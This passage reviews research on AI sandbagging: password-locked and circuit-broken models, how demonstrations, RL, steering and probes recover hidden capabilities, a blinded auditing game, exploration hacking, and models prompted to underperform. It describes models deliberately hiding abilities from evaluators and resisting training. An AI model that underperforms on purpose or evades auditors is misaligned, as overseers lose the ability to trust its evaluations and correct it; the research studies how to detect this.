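In the critique task, the model has to explain why a faulty program is wrong. *Stress-testing capability elicitation by training password-locked models* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2024), a post that accompanied the paper, raises the further worry that a model might sandbag to slow down safety work or to weaken schemes in which AI systems check each other's output. For example, an AI reviewer could hide its ability to find faults, which is the kind of ability the critique task requires.

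The researchers also first trained each weak model to imitate the strong one, which it did poorly. They did this because otherwise Pythia-1B often made no real attempt at the task, whereas an evaluator can usually get a model to at least try.

### One run from locking to unlocking

For the coding task, the researchers divided the 3,837 problems into four groups of about 380, 1,530, 1,150 and 770.

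1. They fine-tune DeepSeek-Coder on GPT-4's solutions to get the strong model.
2. They train Pythia-1B on the strong model's answers to the 380 problems to get the weak model.
3. They go back to the original DeepSeek-Coder and train it on the two-part data set, making eight passes over the 1,530 problems. This gives the locked model.
4. They test the locked model on the 770 problems, once with the password and once without.
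5. They fine-tune it on one or more of GPT-4's solutions to the 1,150 problems, with no password in the prompts.
6. They test it again on the 770 problems, still without the password.

If the score in step 6 reaches the score measured with the password in step 4, the fine-tuning has removed the lock. None of the training steps uses the test problems, so the locked model can't have memorised their answers during the experiment.

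Step 3 starts from the original model because the strong model has already trained on the problems used in the step 5 demonstrations. If the researchers had locked the strong model instead, the demonstrations might have worked by triggering recall of those problems.

A single solution probably did not teach the model to code. Pythia-1B trained on good answers to about 380 problems and still wrote poor code. A seven-billion-parameter model may learn more from each example, but probably not hundreds of times more.

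Another possibility is that any training would damage the lock, whatever the examples contained. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on a few of the weak model's own answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though the locked models had already learned to give such answers. The effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations, and it was strongest with four times as many passes over the data, so it explains only a small part of the main result.

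Roger investigated this odd effect further. Even a bad solution contains some sensible steps, and the model's hidden strong behaviour predicts those steps better than its weak behaviour does, so training on them shifts the model slightly towards the strong behaviour. When he left the tokens in those steps out of the training, the effect shrank by about half, and nobody has a good explanation for the rest.

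On the MATH task, worked examples were very effective as training data but did not unlock the model when placed in the prompt, as we would expect from Hubinger's ranking of tests. Greenblatt and colleagues put up to ten examples in the prompt, and the score stayed low unless the password was there too. Paraphrases of the password and two simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions) also failed. Only text very close to the actual password worked. The researchers made no special effort to make their locks resist prompting, so a cleverer prompt might well succeed.

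### What good demonstrations recover

On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations was not much better than fine-tuning on four. In the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, Krasheninnikov (2024), a co-author of the paper, reports that eight examples were enough to recover most of the hidden performance on MATH.

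"One demonstration" here means many passes over the same example. The researchers tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes and reported whichever gave the best average test score. This choice slightly inflates the result, but with only three options and hundreds of test problems, it can't account for gains of this size. Each fine-tuning run, including the test afterwards, took only about one hour on a single data-centre processor.

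The gated network described earlier may explain why so little training is enough. A locked model already contains the strong behaviour, which gives a good solution a much higher probability than the weak behaviour does. Training can therefore lower the loss on a good solution most quickly by switching the model from the weak behaviour to the strong one, and the switch then applies to other problems. Nobody has shown that this happens inside these particular models, but it fits the small amount of data needed to unlock them.

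Unlocking performance on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Krasheninnikov points out that each example supplies basically one token of information, because the answers are single letters. With four options, that is at most two bits, so 300 examples carry no more than 600 bits, while one solution to a coding problem may run to hundreds of tokens. Single letters are also easier to memorise, so a model can learn that the answer to one question is C without getting better at the others.

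In one experiment, the locked model had less performance to recover on MMLU than on MATH. Without the password, it scored about 35% on MMLU, already above the 25% expected from guessing, and with the password it scored roughly 60%. On MATH, it scored about 3% without the password and about 45% with it.

When the researchers replaced the weak models with others, the results mostly stayed the same. They trained one set of models to imitate a fixed random distribution over tokens, so that without the password the output was gibberish. Demonstrations unlocked these models only slightly less efficiently than the others.

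Their first attempt at a gibberish model had failed. They had tried to make the model give every token the same probability, and the probabilities did end up almost equal. But the tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so a slight remaining preference for the right token was enough to produce the correct answer.

### What poor demonstrations recover

An evaluator may not have good demonstrations, so Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an early open model that is weaker than the locked models are with the password. The locked models then scored higher than Llama 7B, but often still far below their scores with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality did not remove this shortfall.

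A model can do better than the examples it learns from. The researchers think this is probably because the locked model can't fully imitate a weaker model's mistakes. Mistakes are often irregular, so a model capable of the right answer may learn to solve the problem more easily than it learns exactly where Llama goes wrong. With enough training, it learns many of the mistakes too.

This result affects real evaluations, such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities, which the paper cites. In those tests, evaluators fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A low score after such training is weaker evidence of inability than it seems, because the newer model might have learned to perform only at the older model's level.

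The critique task showed that correct demonstrations can also fail to restore full performance. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's reference critiques left the locked model well below its score with the password, no matter how many it was trained on. Fine-tuning on critiques from the strong model closed the gap. The strong model had improved through RL and scored higher than a model trained only to imitate the references. The researchers also suspect that the locked model couldn't fit the references well. An evaluator of an unknown model would not have the strong model's answers and could not know that a better kind of demonstration existed.

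### Unlocking other subjects

An evaluator testing whether a model can help with bioweapons may prefer not to write bioweapons demonstrations, so it would be useful if demonstrations on a harmless subject could unlock the model's capabilities on a dangerous one.

To test whether training on one subject unlocks others, the researchers fine-tuned password-locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single subject and tested them on every subject. On MATH, training on algebra, geometry or number problems alone worked as well as training on a mixture. Training on one level of difficulty also unlocked the others. A single model with locks on both coding and MATH scored about 5% without the password, and demonstrations from either task raised its average across the two to nearly 30%. On MMLU, the benefit varied between subjects such as biology and law. Transfer was also strong with far fewer demonstrations.

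In these experiments, one password unlocked every subject, so the model might have learned a single lock that training on any subject could remove. The researchers therefore trained other models with a different password for each subject. Given the algebra password, these models gave only weak answers to geometry questions, but training on one subject still unlocked the others about as well as before. The researchers suggest that "the right answer" is a more natural concept for a model than "the right answer in biology", so training a model to answer biology questions correctly tends to make it answer correctly in other subjects too.

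Some of these separate locks worked poorly. When each difficulty level in MATH had its own password, the model scored 31% without a password, compared with 4% when one password covered all levels. The model probably had trouble telling the levels apart, so there was less hidden ability for the demonstrations to bring out. The separate locks for algebra, geometry and number problems provide a fairer test, since the model scored only 3% without a password.

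The researchers also left one subject out of the locking, hoping it might offer an easier way to unlock the model. For instance, they locked a model on geometry and number problems but not on algebra. The lock spread to algebra anyway, and the model gave weak algebra answers without the password. Algebra demonstrations then restored its algebra no more efficiently than if the researchers had locked that subject too.

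Training a model to underperform on some subjects can make it underperform on others, and training it to do well on some can restore its performance on the rest.

### Rewards without demonstrations

For some tasks, nobody can write a good answer but anyone can check one. The researchers used two main methods to study this case, giving the locked models only a grade for each answer, 1 if correct and 0 if not.

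In *expert iteration*, the model answers 640 problems, the evaluator keeps the best 64 answers, and the model trains on those. If fewer than 64 are correct, random wrong answers fill the remaining places. The improved model then answers 640 more problems, and so on for 50 rounds.

The other method is based on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same problem. If $y^+$ is the better answer and $y^-$ the worse one, the loss is

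$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before the training, and $\sigma$ is the function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The constant $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the model may depart from the copy. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. In *iterated DPO*, the model writes two new answers to each of about 1,100 problems in every round, so later rounds learn from the answers of an already improved model. The researchers ran 12 rounds and used only the pairs in which the two answers had different grades.

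Both methods need the locked model to be right sometimes. Suppose that it has the same chance of success on every problem. The first round would then supply, on average:

| Chance of a correct answer | Correct answers out of 640 | Correct share of the 64 kept | Usable DPO pairs out of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | about 95% | 198 |
| 1% | 6.4 | 10% | 22 |
| 0.1% | 0.64 | 1% | 2.2 |
| 0.001% | 0.0064 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

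If the model's success rate is 1%, the kept answers are ten times as likely to be correct as its usual ones. Training on them should raise the success rate, and the next round starts from that higher rate. At a success rate of 0.001%, all 50 rounds of expert iteration together would most likely contain no correct answer, so the model would train only on random samples of its own mistakes.

On coding and critiques, expert iteration and iterated DPO recovered most of the hidden performance when the model that the locked one imitated was good enough. When the imitated model was weaker, RL was slower or failed. RL couldn't unlock the models that produced random tokens, although one of them did score above chance after a round of DPO, which surprised the researchers. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations unlocked similar models with little trouble, because it doesn't need the model to produce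 the good answers itself.

RL also did worse on MATH when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at it. The researchers attribute this to the model rarely coming across good solutions. But a score of 3% without the password would give about 19 correct answers out of 640, which should be enough for RL to start with, by the arithmetic above. Perhaps many of those answers were lucky guesses, since the final answer to a MATH problem is often a small whole number. Rewarding a lucky guess also strengthens the bad reasoning that came before it.

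The same arithmetic helps explain Roger's 2023 result. His models had learned to drop the seventh and later numbers every time, so almost all their answers to long sums were wrong in the same way, and RL had few correct answers to reward. The 2024 models imitated a weaker model that was itself an imitation of the strong model. The weaker model sometimes answered correctly, so RL had more to reward.

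Mediocre demonstrations can help RL get started. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a locked coding model on 16 answers from a somewhat better model before starting RL. The locked model often reached a high score in fewer steps than with RL alone. The best point to stop fine-tuning was earlier than the model's score before RL would suggest, perhaps because a model that has memorised 16 answers tries fewer new ones. Hubinger had proposed this combination, and it worked here, though only with models that did not resist it.

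Grading answers on a sliding scale instead of as right or wrong made less difference, though it sped up training somewhat. On the coding task, another language model graded the programs on this scale, and long training against its grades eventually lowered the real score because the programs it rated highly were not always correct.

### Models locked from the start

All these models were locked by a short round of fine-tuning after ordinary pretraining. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often leaves old abilities in place under a thin wrapper, so the locks might have been easy to remove only because they were recent and shallow.

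To find out, the researchers trained networks with 18 million parameters that were password-locked from the start of training. The task used 32 simple functions that each turn four digits into four others. The prompt names two functions and gives four digits, and the network has to apply the functions in order. Without the password, the network performs a weak version of the task, in which 16 of the functions leave the digits unchanged. For example, if the first function normally turns 1 6 1 8 into 0 9 0 7, the network might leave it as 1 6 1 8.

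Some networks learned the weak and strong answers together from random starting weights. Others first learned only the strong answers and were then locked by fine-tuning. The networks locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same level. Among those locked by fine-tuning, a longer round of locking made the lock harder to remove.

Greenblatt and colleagues take this as support for their main results, since the networks locked from the start did eventually recover, and the number of demonstrations was still small even after a fourfold increase. That is a fair reading for these networks, but the trend is not reassuring, because they are hundreds of times smaller than the main models and were trained for far less time than a modern language model. A lock that formed over a full pretraining run might be harder to remove than either kind.

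### Locked models and natural hidden abilities

Unlocking a model that researchers locked on purpose is different from finding an ability that became hidden for other reasons. The researchers list several differences.

A locked model can follow a simple rule of answering well when given the password and poorly otherwise. A natural ability might depend on context in much more complicated ways. To partly address this objection, the researchers replaced the password with a change of language and notation. One model learned to solve math problems in English but to give weak answers when the problems were in Spanish and used plain-text notation. It never saw a good answer in that format during the locking, yet a few demonstrations unlocked it, so the result doesn't depend on a fixed string of words. But the rule was still clear, and the model showed its full mathematical ability whenever the problem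 was in English, so the objection still stands for abilities without such a clear trigger.

The strong behaviour may also be unusually easy to elicit, because the researchers trained it into the model. Good answers made up half of the situations in the locking data, so they were the obvious alternative to the weak answers. An ability that a model picked up from scattered web pages might be much harder to elicit. The researchers accept this, and conclude that their results apply less to ordinary elicitation failures than to deliberate sandbagging. They argue that good answers are probably easy to elicit from a model that underperforms on purpose, which is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. The objection still holds for ordinary failures, so the number of demonstrations in these experiments is best read as a figure for easy cases.

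Researchers have suggested ways to make password-locked models a better test of elicitation methods. The hidden behaviour could be one that the original model produces only occasionally, or one that emerges from several simpler skills without direct training. The weak answers could come from the capable model itself, instructed to be incompetent, because it would be easier for the model to imitate these than a different model's mistakes. Later researchers have also built models that are harder to unlock, including those in *The Elicitation Game*.

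The RL results are probably too optimistic for a model that sandbags on purpose. The weak models had been trained to imitate the strong ones, so the locked models were, in a sense, trying to answer well, and they occasionally succeeded. A model deliberately hiding an ability could avoid ever giving a good answer, which is called exploration hacking, and the random-token models show what happens then. Nobody has a general answer to this objection beyond supplying demonstrations where possible.

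A commenter on Roger's 2023 work asked why anyone needs to train a locked model. An evaluator could instead connect a good model and a bad one to a program that checks each prompt for the password and chooses which model answers. This would take fewer resources and hide the ability more reliably.

The objection is a good one for a test that only sends prompts, since the two designs would look the same from outside. The replies pointed to differences in how the designs can be inspected and trained. Anyone who reads the code can see such a switch, but nobody can currently recognise a lock from a model's weights, so a locked model would be more useful to a company that wanted to deceive auditors. If the program sends every prompt without the password to the bad model, fine-tuning changes only that model. Training on demonstrations would then fail to unlock the good behaviour, but we would learn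 nothing from the failure about how training works in a single network. A gradual switch that training can adjust, like the gate $g$ in the earlier illustration, would avoid this problem, and Roger thought such a design could be useful for worst-case tests. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the fine-tuning experiments, which need both behaviours to share one set of weights.

Roger and Greenblatt also worry that unlocking may not spread to other subjects in a model that resists it. Nothing in their experiments opposed the spread, so training on algebra also restored performance on geometry. A model that was sandbagging strategically might give good answers on the subject it was trained on and continue to underperform elsewhere. With very few demonstrations and hundreds of passes over them, it might even learn to answer well only when a problem looks familiar. They propose having a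 second team periodically retrain the model to be as uncooperative as possible while still fitting the training data. Until someone has done this, the transfer between subjects is evidence only about models that don't resist, and evaluators should prefer demonstrations on the dangerous task itself.

Even so, they thought it likely that, on tasks as narrow as MATH, about 100 ideal demonstrations would close 95% of the gap for a strategic sandbagger built like today's models. Krasheninnikov drew a similar but more cautious conclusion, calling the work a slight update against sandbagging being a big problem. That caution seems right, because the experiments don't show what happens when someone lacks good demonstrations or access to the model's weights, though they make it hard to believe that a well-practised skill in a seven-billion-parameter model could stay hidden from someone who has both.

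A company that wanted to hide an ability could also interfere with the unlocking. It could refuse to let auditors fine-tune the model, or run the fine-tuning for them and rig the result. It could train the model so that later fine-tuning fails or ruins the model, a technique other researchers have proposed for preventing harmful uses of published models. None of the locks in the 2024 experiments had such a defence, so the results apply to auditors who control the training themselves.

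## Harder-to-unlock models and blinded audits

The locks in the 2024 experiments had no defense against unlocking, and the researchers knew which models were locked. An evaluator of an unfamiliar model can't assume either. Later researchers made models that were harder to unlock, and others asked auditors to identify the underperforming models without telling them how any of the models had been trained.

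### Locks inside the network

Ordinary password-locking trains a model only on the answers it should give. Without the password, the network may still work out a good answer internally and replace it only near the end. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and five co-authors added *circuit-breaking*, which other researchers had developed to stop models from writing harmful text. Circuit-breaking also trains the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. On prompts without the password, the training pushes the activations away from their normal values, so later layers don't receive the information needed to produce a good answer.

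Hofstätter's team tried several ways to open both kinds of lock. They put worked examples in the prompt and used prefilling, which means writing the first few words of the answer and letting the model continue. They used activation steering, which changes the activations directly while the model runs. They also fine-tuned the models, either on correct answers to the task or on examples of complying with requests that a model would normally refuse (anti-refusal training).

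On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the hidden ability of both the password-locked and circuit-broken models, but steering did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators can do it.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on the Mistral models that Hofstätter's team had locked. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model then answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

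| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| SFT with a small adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| SFT of all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

No method worked on all four models. Prefilling worked well on three, but the circuit-broken instruct model, which had been trained to follow instructions, still did no better than guessing. Worked examples unlocked both password-locked models but neither circuit-broken one. An evaluator who tried only one method could easily have concluded that a model lacked a capability that another method would have revealed.

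The poor results of SFT on the password-locked models seem surprising after the 2024 experiments. But this fine-tuning used only a few demonstrations, and Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred when each answer was a single letter. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points when all the weights of the password-locked base model were trained. The demonstrations were still useful, since a method that trained far fewer parameters on the same number of them reached about 52% on both password-locked models. So SFT can fail to bring out an ability that is present, at least when demonstrations are few and short.

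### Does steering really fail?

The usual form of steering adds a fixed vector to the activations, to push the model from one kind of behaviour towards another. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that this was the wrong operation. They first find a direction $v$, of length one, along which the locked and unlocked activations differ. They then replace the activations $h$ with

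$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t\,v.$$

The first two terms remove the activations' component along $v$, and the last term sets it to $t$, its average value when the model answers honestly.

In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the activations lay at about −28 along this direction when the model was locked and at 68 when it was unlocked. Moving the locked model's activations to 68 unlocked it, but accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved them about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose steeply. Moving them only to 0 therefore did little.

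Across eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters, this method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores. On the password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 94% and 99%, but it recovered only 44% on a Gemma model from the same collection. So the earlier failure had a lot to do with the kind of steering. But the method needs examples of the model behaving honestly, which the researchers got by supplying the password. When they didn't use the password at all, the method recovered only about 28%.

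Circuit-broken models were much harder to unlock. Le and colleagues built their own, and their steering method slightly worsened its performance. Even fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the performance gap. The model still had the ability, since it scored within four points of its ceiling when the prompt contained the password.

That fine-tuning result conflicts with the Hofstätter team's recommendation, and with the 55% to 58% that SFT reached on one of their circuit-broken models. Perhaps circuit-breaking varies in strength between models. Either way, an evaluator who fine-tuned the rebuilt model and saw little improvement would have been wrong to conclude that it had no hidden capabilities.

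The circuit-broken model from Hofstätter's team shows that scoring can also mislead. After steering, the correct answer letter often had the highest probability, and by that measure steering recovered 89% of the gap. But the text the model then wrote was often incoherent, and recovery was 35% when the researchers counted only coherent answers.

Incoherent text is also a sign of hidden capabilities. Circuit-breaking is meant to disrupt what a model writes, so a circuit-broken model may be hard to unlock but still easy to notice. A blinded test is needed to find out whether people can spot a model whose poor answers look like genuine mistakes.

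### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a blinded audit in 2025. One team prepared five models and a set of tasks. Some models underperformed on at least one task. The others were harmless, though a few had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four auditors had to estimate how likely each model was to be underperforming, and on which tasks.

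A model counted as underperforming if the password raised its score on some task by at least ten percentage points. A harmless model had to score within five points of the model it came from. The auditors could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model they knew to be harmless, but not with the other four. To win, they had to put the probability of underperformance at 90% or more for every underperforming model and 50% or less for every harmless one, with written evidence that a referee could follow.

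They began with a trial game of 40 person-hours on five simpler models and got four right. They identified one underperforming model because its programs contained mistakes that looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task required two. They gave the other underperforming model a 49% probability of underperforming, so they narrowly failed to win.

In the final game, the auditors examined five new models. They spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring activations, and then up to 80 more with permission to train the models. They got no feedback on their performance between the two stages. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was underperforming.

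| Model | What it actually did | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Without training access, the auditors classified only Oak correctly. They trusted Cedar so much that they called it the only model fit to deploy. With training access, they classified Cedar and Maple correctly but wrongly dropped their suspicion of Oak.

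A standard score for such forecasts is the average squared difference between the probability and the truth, where the truth is 1 for an underperforming model and 0 for a harmless one. The auditors scored 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better. However, Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence, because they could not win the game with a suspicion below 90%.

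### Why the auditors suspected the wrong models

The auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. Its mistakes were the kind a smaller model makes and showed no sign of being deliberate. But the harmless models raised many suspicions. For example, an AI agent helping to read the transcripts reported that Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on a set of hard science questions was suspiciously close to 50%.

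Yew was a copy of the small reference model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors expected a network of that size to perform better, so its ordinary failures, such as repeating commands that had already failed, seemed deliberate to them. The same behaviour had not concerned them in the reference model.

Prompting did no better at telling the models apart. The auditors tried appeals to effort, expert personas, Bible verses and instructions to do badly, reasoning that an irrelevant prompt would improve only a model that was hiding capabilities. Harmless models improved too, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. Oak's 8-point gain on the hacking exercises led the auditors to suspect, correctly, that it was underperforming there, but they had similar evidence against harmless models.

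The auditors needed to compare each model with the same model before it was trained to underperform. After the game, the researchers found that underperforming models generally gained more from prompts than the originals did. An outside auditor would rarely have a trusted original to compare with.

### What the probes picked up

The most useful evidence in the first phase came from inside the models. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads some property from a network's activations. The auditors' probes computed

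$$P(\text{dishonest}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and $w$ and $b$ come from training. To train them, the auditors gave each model true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, and fitted $w$ and $b$ to tell the two instructions apart. They then ran the probes while the models worked on the tasks.

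The probes gave elevated scores on Cedar across many tasks, more consistently than on any other model. Later checks supported this result, because the scores were lower when the prompt contained the password, even among questions with the same outcome. The tic-tac-toe scores made less sense, because the probes indicated more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

The auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on them, and they had some reason. On Baobab and Oak, the probes often reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options. On Maple, the scores looked high only because the auditors had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger, more varied set. Oak's probes also did not respond to underperformance. Their scores did not rise when the auditors told Oak to do badly, so the auditors ignored them.

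After the game, the researchers trained new probes on examples of models instructed to underperform. These did about as well as the first ones. They reacted to Cedar on the hacking exercises and in tic-tac-toe, but missed its underperformance on reasoning puzzles and missed Oak altogether.

A probe trained on role-played dishonesty can therefore detect some real underperformance, which reading the transcripts did not. But an auditor with one unfamiliar model can't tell whether the probe will work on it, as it does on Cedar, or fail, as it does on Oak.

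### What one demonstration did

In the second phase, the auditors fine-tuned models for many passes on a single correct solution from a stronger model and kept whichever version scored best. They changed their minds about Cedar because fine-tuning raised its scores above the password-unlocked level on every task they tried, with the largest gains where it had been holding back most.

They ran out of time before they could do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it afterwards, training on one demonstration raised Oak's score from 28% to roughly 63%. The password had raised it only to 41%, and the original Llama-3.3-70B scored 56%. Because Oak outscored the original model after training, the gain overstated how much Oak had been underperforming.

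Harmless models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the auditors suspicious of it, and the small reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. In tic-tac-toe, several models jumped to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

Anti-refusal training soon stopped Cedar and Oak from refusing requests, but they did not get better at the tasks and got worse at most of them. Earlier researchers, including Hofstätter's team, had unlocked models this way. Taylor and colleagues point out that the earlier training data was often much closer to the tests, so those models may have improved through practice on similar questions rather than by learning not to refuse.

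### How much ten models can tell us

Auditors missed Cedar's hidden ability despite 160 person-hours of careful work, so clean transcripts and a poor response to prompts do not rule out such an ability. One counterexample is enough to show this, however many models were in the game.

The audit was too small to estimate how often auditors would succeed. Coin tosses would get at most one of five models right 19% of the time, so the first-phase result doesn't even show that the auditors did worse than chance. There was only one team, and it could not repeat the game once it knew the answers. With a few more hours, the auditors would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew, bringing their score to four out of five, but that is a judgment made in hindsight.

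The evidence that one demonstration can unlock a model is also weaker than it looks. The two games contained four underperforming models, all built from Llama-3.3-70B. If the method worked on only half of such models, it would still unlock all four about 6% of the time. The result is more believable because the 2024 experiments found the same thing with different models on tasks with long answers.

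All of these models also learned directly when to underperform. A model that had to work this out by reasoning might be easier to catch, because it could leave traces in its written reasoning, or harder to catch, because it could adapt to the auditors' methods.

### Removing underperformance and detecting it

An evaluator can correct for underperformance without first diagnosing it, by fine-tuning every model on good demonstrations and using the score afterwards. If a model was holding back, the new score includes what it hid. If it was harmless and only needed an example of what the task required, the higher score is still a better guide to what it can do.

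A detector that relies on score gains can raise a false alarm on a harmless model. On the science questions, the password raised Cedar's score by 8 points, while one demonstration raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10. An auditor who sees a 10-point gain can't tell from its size whether the model was underperforming or had just never been given a good example.

False alarms matter even more when real cases are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 100 underperforms on purpose, and that a test catches every such model but also flags a fifth of the harmless ones. Out of 100 models, it would flag about 21, only one of which would be underperforming on purpose. The auditors in the game had a much easier task, because two out of five models were underperforming on purpose.

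Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tasks they test, whether or not they suspect a model of hiding an ability. That seems right for judging how dangerous a model is. Detection is still useful, because a higher score after training doesn't show whether the model hid the ability on purpose. If it did, the developer has reason to distrust its behaviour elsewhere.

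Training away underperformance also has limits. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs good demonstrations, which nobody may be able to write for open-ended work such as research, and a model with its own style of reasoning may get worse if it has to copy another model's. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade answers, but Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning, whereas SFT on benign examples quickly recovered the ability.

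### When unlocking spreads to other tasks

In the 2024 experiments, training a model on algebra also restored its performance on geometry, even when the two subjects had different passwords. In the audit, training on one task sometimes did not improve performance on another. These results are compatible because the 2024 model had been holding back on algebra, while in those audit cases the model had not been holding back on the task used for training.

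Cedar held back on almost everything. After one demonstration on the science questions, it gained 17 points on the hacking exercises and 41 in tic-tac-toe. Oak held back only on the hacking exercises. One demonstration from the reasoning puzzles raised its score on those puzzles by 7 points but did not change its hacking score. The auditors mistook the gain's failure to spread to other tasks for a sign that Oak was harmless.

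The gated network described earlier suggests why, though nobody has shown that Oak works like this. If a model performs below its ability on the training task, its strong and weak parts give different outputs, so training on a demonstration opens the gate for every task that depends on that gate. If the model already performs as well as it can, the parts give the same output. Training may still improve the answers by changing other weights, but it doesn't change the gate.

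Roger's 2023 models fit the same pattern, since training them on short sums they already got right hardly improved their answers to long ones. In Le and colleagues' models, by contrast, a steering direction measured on locked school-science questions also unlocked answers to dangerous-biology questions under the same lock.

Training a model on a task where it holds back does not always improve its other scores, though. Cedar also underperformed in tic-tac-toe, yet a tic-tac-toe demonstration barely raised its other scores. It could probably fit the demonstration by memorising a sequence of moves, without using the hidden ability. Gains on other tasks also do not prove that a model was hiding something. The harmless reference model gained 10 points on reasoning puzzles from a coding demonstration, as many as it gained from practising the puzzles themselves.

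This matters for an evaluator who, to avoid writing weapons demonstrations, trains the model on ordinary chemistry instead. If the model is performing below its ability on all of chemistry, this training may well restore its performance on weapons questions too. If it is underperforming only on weapons questions, the training probably won't help, and the evaluator won't be able to tell whether the low score reflects inability.

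## Deliberate underperformance in ordinary and frontier models

The locked models and the audited ones underperformed because researchers had trained them to. Ordinary models were not trained this way, but a prompt can tell them to do badly or give them a reason to. They might also hold back when nobody has suggested it. If a model fails when instructed to, that shows it can sandbag but is weak evidence that it would do so on its own.

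### Told to do badly

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that the leading models of the time could follow an instruction to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on general tests. A dishonest company could therefore lower the scores that regulators care about most without retraining the model.

An evaluator who suspects this could borrow a test that neuropsychologists use on people who may be faking a memory problem. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Someone who guesses every time gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of

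$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 4.3.$$

A score of 10 is about 3.5 standard deviations below the average for guessing, and a guesser would score that low only about once in 7,000 tests. Anyone who scores 10 probably recognises many of the right answers and avoids them.

The test only detects underperformance that pushes a score below chance. Suppose a model knows 80 of the answers on a 100-question test with four choices per question, and it deliberately performs like a model that knows only 20. The weaker model would get those 20 right and guess about 20 of the other 80 correctly, for a score of about 40. If the stronger model also scores 40, it is well above the chance score of 25, so the test doesn't detect the underperformance.

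In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the test on three small open models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so guessing scores 10%. Cacioli told each model to underperform deliberately, as if it were a much weaker model, and had it answer 500 questions in each of four subjects. A score of about 6% would have been convincing evidence that a model was avoiding correct answers, but the lowest of the twelve scores was 15.6%.

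The instruction had little effect on Qwen and Phi, and between 61% and 89% of their answers in each subject stayed the same. Llama's answers did change, but they shifted towards the middle of the list rather than away from the correct options. It chose option E or F 58% of the time, and on physics questions where E was correct, its score rose by 33 percentage points.

If the correct answers on a multiple-choice test are spread evenly across positions, a model that always picks the same position scores about as well as one that guesses at random. This strategy can lower its score to chance but not reliably below it.

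Qwen and Phi could identify correct answers well enough to avoid them. When Cacioli prompted them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored between 2.4% and 12.0% and Phi between 3.0% and 8.4%. So a score near chance may mean that the model can't identify the correct answers, or only that it gets questions wrong by a cruder method than avoiding those answers.

In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the drift to E and F came from the original order of the options. After the options were rotated so that every answer moved to a new letter, Llama still chose E about half the time. It got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. But on individual questions it kept the same letter only 37.3% of the time, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance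 as proof of a fixed-position rule. The model seems to have a strong preference for some positions, which the content of a question can still override.

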